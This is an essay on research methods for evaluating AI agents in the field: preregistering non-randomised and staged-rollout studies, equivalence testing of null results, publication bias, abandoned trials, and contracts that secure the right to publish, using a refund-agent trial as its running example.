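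In simulations, the correction brought false positives close to 5%. It requires the same model to remain available, and it doesn't account for a person rewriting the instructions after seeing results. It also works poorly with open-ended requests, because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. It is useful for exploratory findings, but the main result should come from an analysis the agent had no part in choosing after the data arrived.

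#### What to register about the AI

| Item | Entry for the refund trial |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated version and settings |
| Instructions | Full text, with no hint of the result anyone hopes for |
| Data | Only scrambled data until the code is final |
| Judgement calls | The analyst records a choice and a reason before asking the agent |
| Calculations | Saved code produces every number in the report |
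| Runs | One run of the final code on the real data; the outside body keeps all session logs |
| Conclusion | Fixed wording for each range of results |
| Checking | A second analyst reads the code and runs it again |

The entry on calculations follows Meta's practice of letting the model choose the procedures and having ordinary code compute the figures. The restriction on data must be enforced technically, because an agent with access to the whole folder may open the outcome file while looking for something else.

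The second analyst needs to know the methods well. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science assessment with an agent. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to check the agent's work.

### Registering a study without random assignment

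Some operators have already given the agent to everyone, and others refuse to assign it at random. Registration is harder to trust in these cases because the data may already exist. EGAP's deadline for registering an observational study is before any analysis, including descriptive statistics such as averages.

The economist Fiona Burlig argued in 2018 that registering observational work can still be credible when researchers collect the data themselves, when they study something that hasn't happened yet, or when somebody else controls access to the data. In each case, outsiders can check that the researchers wrote the plan before they could see the outcomes.

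For an agent study, controlled access means that the operator sends its records to an outside custodian, such as a university data centre. The custodian releases everything except the outcomes, which it holds back until the plan has a registry time stamp. Its access log is evidence that the researchers did not have the outcomes before they registered the plan. Alternatively, the researchers send their code to the custodian, which runs it, and never handle the outcomes themselves.

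A custodian can show only that the researchers hadn't seen the outcomes. The retailer's managers have probably seen them, and can steer the study by suggesting which months or departments to look at. Future data are better evidence because nobody has seen next quarter's appeals. The operator could still choose a quarter when it knows a simpler refund policy will take effect, so the entry should list any other changes it has planned.

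#### Staged rollouts

Sites still waiting for the agent can serve as a comparison even if nobody randomised the order. Suppose accuracy rises from 68% to 76% at sites that get the agent and from 71% to 74% at those still waiting. The estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. This estimate is right only if accuracy at both sets of sites would have changed by the same amount without the agent, which is doubtful if managers gave the agent first to sites that were already improving.

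The plan should state who chose the rollout order and why, how many months of earlier data the team will use to compare trends, and what difference in trends would make it withdraw the causal claim. It should also allow only sites that don't yet have the agent to serve as comparisons. Suppose the agent raises a site's accuracy by 2 points in the first month and by a total of 6 by the second, as staff learn to use it. If a second site starts a month after the first, its accuracy rises by 2 points while the first site's rises by another 4. An analyst who used the first site as the comparison would conclude that the agent lowered accuracy by 2 points, although it helped at both sites.

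#### Log studies

A log study compares past cases that an agent handled with those that workers handled. Its main problem is that a person or software chose which cases went to the agent. Suppose the agent and the workers are equally good, and both get 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right. If 80% of the agent's cases are easy but only 40% of the workers' are, the agent will score 84% and the workers 72%.

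Registering the comparison wouldn't remove that 12-point gap, and adding more cases would only make the wrong answer more precise. The plan can commit the team to comparing requests of similar difficulty, using measures recorded before anyone handled the requests. It can also name an outcome that the agent couldn't have affected, such as how often the same customers had complained in the previous year. If the two groups already differed on that outcome, the team has reason to doubt its main comparison. Passing this check doesn't prove that the groups were alike in everything that matters.

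#### Reports from a single site

A clinic that installs an agent to rebook missed appointments may have only its own figures from before and after the change. It can register the outcomes, the dates and the rule for counting failures, which keeps it from picking the best month afterwards. The clinic can then establish what the agent cost, what went wrong and whether missed appointments fell, but a before–after comparison can't show that the agent caused the fall.

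Sometimes the clinic can do better by switching the agent on and off in randomly chosen weeks. With six weeks on and six off, there are 924 possible schedules, enough for a proper test. This works only if the agent's effects don't carry over into the following week, so it suits reminders and rebooking better than anything that changes how staff work.

Even an operator that began with a randomised trial may be unable to measure effects that take years to appear. Once Alibaba had given its agent to all its workers, it no longer had a comparison group. If workers who rely on an agent gradually forget the refund policy, for example, a 17-day trial would be too short to detect it, and the operator couldn't use later records to separate this effect from those of other changes.

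## Reporting null results and abandoned studies

Many agent studies will find no significant effect, even if the team follows its plan exactly. The team then has to establish whether the agent makes little difference or the study was too imprecise to tell. Someone also has to publish the result, and that is less likely to happen if the developer hoped to advertise a gain or a manager has already bought the agent.

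### A negligible effect or too little evidence

Suppose the refund trial finds that the agent raised accuracy by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 2 points. The gain isn't significant, but that doesn't show that the agent makes no difference. To show that any difference is negligible, the team needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. In the usual version, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, the team sets a lower and an upper limit, then tests whether the effect is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the team can treat the effect as negligible.

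Suppose also that a wrong decision costs the retailer $12 instead of $15. The agent then has to prevent 5 wrong decisions per 100 requests to pay for itself (0.60 / 12 = 0.05), so the limits are −5 and +5 points. The estimate is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2 standard errors below the upper limit (p = 0.023) and (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 above the lower one (p = 0.001), so both tests succeed. A quicker way to reach the same answer is to check that the 90% interval, −2.3 to 4.3, lies inside the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided.

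With a standard error of 3.5 points, the interval would run from −4.8 to 6.8. The trial would be inconclusive, because the agent might be worth buying or might do almost 5 points of damage. "No significant effect" would fit both trials, so a report needs to give the interval and the limits.

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) adds a test of whether an effect is larger than the limits. The test succeeds if the whole 95% interval lies beyond one limit. The table applies both tests, and the ordinary test against zero, to five invented results.

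| Gain and standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion with limits of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | −2.9 to 4.9 | Negligible |
| 1 and 3.5 | −4.8 to 6.8 | −5.9 to 7.9 | Inconclusive |
| 3 and 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | A gain, but too small to matter |
| 6 and 2 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 2.1 to 9.9 | A gain, but possibly too small to matter |
| 10 and 2 | 6.7 to 13.3 | 6.1 to 13.9 | Large enough to matter |

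The 6-point gain is the easiest to oversell. It is significant and the estimate is above 5, yet the true gain could be 3.

Isager and Fitzgerald give the example of a company that tests a sales tactic in some of its branches. The company will ban the tactic if it clearly loses more than $10,000 a month, require it if it clearly gains more than that, and let branches choose if the effect is negligible. If the result is inconclusive, the company keeps collecting data until it can reach a conclusion. An operator who copies that last step should first register boundaries for repeated looks at the data.

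A convincing null result also takes planning. If the agent had no effect, the refund trial as planned would have only about a 59% chance of showing that any effect is within ±5 points, and a 26% chance of showing that it is within ±4. Grading 40 cases per worker before launch and 40 after would raise the 26% to about 86%.

### Setting the limits in advance

If a wrong decision costs $15, as the retailer originally estimated, the limits are ±4 points. The interval from −2.3 to 4.3 then crosses the upper limit, so the same trial becomes inconclusive. A manager could change the conclusion by revising that estimate after seeing the result. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) points out that very wide limits make a claim of equivalence meaningless, and that nobody is sure how much bias comes from choosing limits afterwards.

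When researchers have no practical basis for setting limits, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. This is a poor rule for a team with a stake in the result, because a noisier trial gets wider limits. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the limits would be about ±10, and a trial that can't rule out a 6-point gain would count as showing a negligible effect. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, makes the better suggestion of asking independent experts or the people affected what the smallest meaningful effect would be.

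Fitzgerald also shows how often economists overstate null results. Of 279 claims of no effect in the abstracts of five leading journals, more than 72% had no qualification such as a mention of statistical significance. Fitzgerald reproduced 876 estimates behind 135 of the claims and ran equivalence tests on them with lenient limits. Between 36% and 63% failed, depending on the method. One set of limits was ±0.2 standard deviations, which would be about 9 points in the refund trial.

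The team should apply these limits to the result corrected for graders' mistakes, as with the largest acceptable fall in accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity sum to 1.7, the correction raises the 1-point gain to 1.4 points and widens the 90% interval to run from −3.3 to 6.1. The trial then no longer passes, even with limits of ±5.

### What happens when only gains are published

Suppose 40 firms each test the same agent, which truly raises accuracy by 2 points, and each study has a standard error of 2 points. A gain must be at least 3.9 points to be significant, and about seven firms will observe one that large by chance. If only those seven publish, their results will average 5 points. A reader who pools them will get a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 6.5 points, which excludes the true effect. Pooling all 40 studies would estimate the effect correctly to within about 0.6 points.

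A retailer that needs a gain of 4 points to break even would buy the agent because of the seven published studies and lose money. This could happen even if all seven followed a perfect plan, because the distortion comes entirely from the 33 studies that nobody published.

In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 survey experiments that a US government-funded programme had run after peer review. They could count the unpublished studies because all the experiments came from this one programme. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results. A digest for science editors, EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), gives the publication rates as about 60% and 20%.

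The gap was even larger, at 60 percentage points, for whether researchers wrote up the study at all. Much of the loss happened before a paper reached any journal, so more open-minded editors could not have prevented it.

Publishing even a minority of null results helps a great deal. If the 40 firms published at the rates that Franco and colleagues found, about 11 studies would appear, averaging 2.8 points instead of 5. But firms probably publish fewer of their null results than academics do, because firms don't need publications.

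Journals can also decide whether to publish a paper before anyone knows the results, a format called a registered report. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is hard to believe because, even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting an effect would find support only 80% of the time.

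Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the share of positive results without any change in bias.

### A null result in full

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result in unusual detail. The AI only advised people in a laboratory, so the trial wasn't a field study of an agent. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using materials chosen for safety. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

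The team registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began, naming completion of three core tasks as the primary outcome. It registered a full statistical plan later, while the analysts still didn't know who was in which group. The team also disclosed two changes, both made while the analysts were still blind, so there was little opportunity to favour either group. It replaced its planned test with one better suited to small numbers of successes, and it lowered the threshold for success on one core task to a fifth of the original.

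| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Secondary: cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Supporting: cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

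The trial looks more informative when the effect is measured in percentage points. An interval calculated from the published counts runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7, which excludes the 15-point rise that biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. Whether the result shows a negligible effect or is simply inconclusive therefore depends on the scale and on the limits for what counts as negligible, and a team should register both.

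The secondary findings are more favourable to AI but less certain. The significant result for cell culture leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing four secondary outcomes. In a model fitted after the trial, which they label as post hoc, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also write that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", which is a stronger claim than the result for all participants supports.

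In a post for METR, one of the trial's co-authors wrote that the result surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Lowering them was reasonable because the trial contradicted a prediction recorded in advance. The co-author also warned that such trials might underestimate how much AI can help people who have had more time to learn to use it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

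This null result was probably easier to publish than one about a refund agent would be. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, who have reason to welcome evidence that their models give novices little dangerous help. The advisory board that authorised publication included a representative from each of two funders. Nothing suggests that they interfered, but a registration should name anyone who can block publication.

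### Studies that stop early

Abandoned studies distort the evidence even if every finished study is published. Suppose an agent has no effect, and firms abandon any trial that looks negative halfway through. If the finished trials each have a standard error of 2 points, their estimates will average a gain of about 1.1 points.

A team that stops a study should publish the date, the reason, who made the decision and which results they had seen. It should also report the results so far for every registered outcome, with uncertainty intervals. A compromised study can still be useful, as METR's second trial with programmers was, if readers know what went wrong.

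Pilots are easier to lose track of than trials because teams seldom register them. The Center for Global Development (CGD) reports that Uganda's government became so frustrated with scattered mobile-health pilots that it put a moratorium on them in 2012. CGD proposes a public registry of pilots that never led to a trial, with prizes for verified entries. This could work for academics and charities, but a prize is unlikely to persuade a developer to publicise a failed product, so an operator should make disclosure a condition of hosting the pilot.

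CGD also wants a registry where researchers post midway and final results before they write a paper. Final results would reach other operators while the model is still in use. Posting midway results is riskier in an agent study because the developer could change the agent in response, and workers might change how they use it. The registry could accept those results on time and keep them sealed until the last case.

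### The right to publish

The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies of how AI affects human performance. Nine were public and four were under review. The experts did not expect the other three to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so nobody outside those projects can tell whether they found anything unwelcome.

One expert said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that researchers don't always have the bargaining power to get one. They have the most power before the study starts, when the operator still wants their help and nobody knows the result. For the refund trial, the contract might read:

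> The research team will publish the result for every registered outcome, whatever it is, within 90 days of the last case. The retailer and the developer will see the report 30 days before publication. They may ask the team to remove customers' data, security details and the agent's instructions, but not a result or its interval. The outside body will settle any dispute within ten days. If anyone stops the trial early, the team will publish the reason and the results so far within 60 days. The outside body will keep a copy of the data and may publish the results if the team does not. The retailer will pay the last fifth of the team's fee once the results are public. The team will call the effect negligible only if the 90% interval for the corrected result lies between −4 and +4 points. If the results establish neither a negligible effect nor one large enough to matter, the team will state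 this in the report's summary.

Holding back part of the fee follows a suggestion by Franco and colleagues, quoted in BITSS's *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, that funders could impose costs on researchers who don't write up their results. The withheld money gives the team a reason to publish but doesn't restrain the retailer, so the outside body needs its own copy of the data.

### Deadlines

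US law requires researchers to post summary results for many drug and medical device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, roughly when they collect the last data on the primary outcome, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data* (2026). In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by this requirement and past their deadline. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

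The FDA can also impose fines, but it first sends a warning and may then send a formal notice (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*). *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) notes that the March reminders sought voluntary compliance with long-standing requirements. Two companies received noncompliance letters in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). After campaigners petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its warnings but refused to commit to fines (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

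About 70% of these studies had posted something even without a firm threat of fines, though some would have done so without a law. A deadline also lets outsiders see who is late. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, can list overdue trials by sponsor only because the registry shows when each trial ended. An agent study's entry should therefore state the date results are due.

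The law covers FDA-regulated products, so it wouldn't apply to a refund agent. A year would also be too long, since developers typically release three new generations of models in that time. The contract's 90 days leave time to measure the refund trial's slowest outcome, the share of refusals that the retailer reverses within 60 days.

### Acceptance before results

*Registered Reports*, by Foster, Karlan and Miguel, describes a pilot of registered reports that the *Journal of Development Economics* began in March 2018. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers have results. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the data are good and the team followed the design. The editors promised to be reasonable about changes that authors disclose. Authors who change something major, such as the primary hypothesis,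 can withdraw the paper and resubmit it in the ordinary way.

The commitment binds only the journal. Authors may take the finished paper to a more prestigious journal first, or never submit it. The format therefore removes one reason for withholding a null result, the fear that no journal will take it, but it can't make an operator release the data. Of 36 editors at journals with such a format who answered a survey, 92% thought it could reduce publication bias, but 44% reported few submissions.

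Time is probably the main obstacle for an agent study, because a developer may replace the model while reviewers are still reading the plan. Academics who study a year-long rollout can wait for the reviewers' decision, but a team with a four-week window usually can't. Such a team can still register its study, sign a contract that protects its right to publish, and post its results without a journal.

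### Firms' reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is reasonable. A list of the refund agent's mistakes could show fraudsters which false claims it accepts, and case records contain customers' private details. But the overall gain in accuracy reveals neither, so these reasons don't justify withholding it. Withholding too much can also make a published result useless. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts said it was often very difficult to tell from developers' reports what a study had involved, such as whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

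A more serious objection is that if a retailer publishes a null result, its rivals learn that the agent isn't worth buying without having to run their own study. The retailer gets nothing in return unless its rivals publish too. Retailers could solve this by sending their results to a trade body or a university, which would publish every result without the firms' names. Each retailer would then contribute one imprecise study and get the combined evidence from all of them. The trade body or university would need to register every study at the start, or firms could still hold back disappointing results.

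A duty to publish may also discourage some firms from running trials, but refusing before the results exist does much less harm than withholding them afterwards. Suppose ten of the 40 firms drop out because of the duty, for reasons unrelated to how well the agent would work for them. The other 30 would still average about 2 points, give or take 0.7, which is far closer to the truth than the average from the seven firms that published only because they had found a gain. If firms refuse because they expect bad results, the average will be too high, so the host should also publish how many firms it invited and how many declined.
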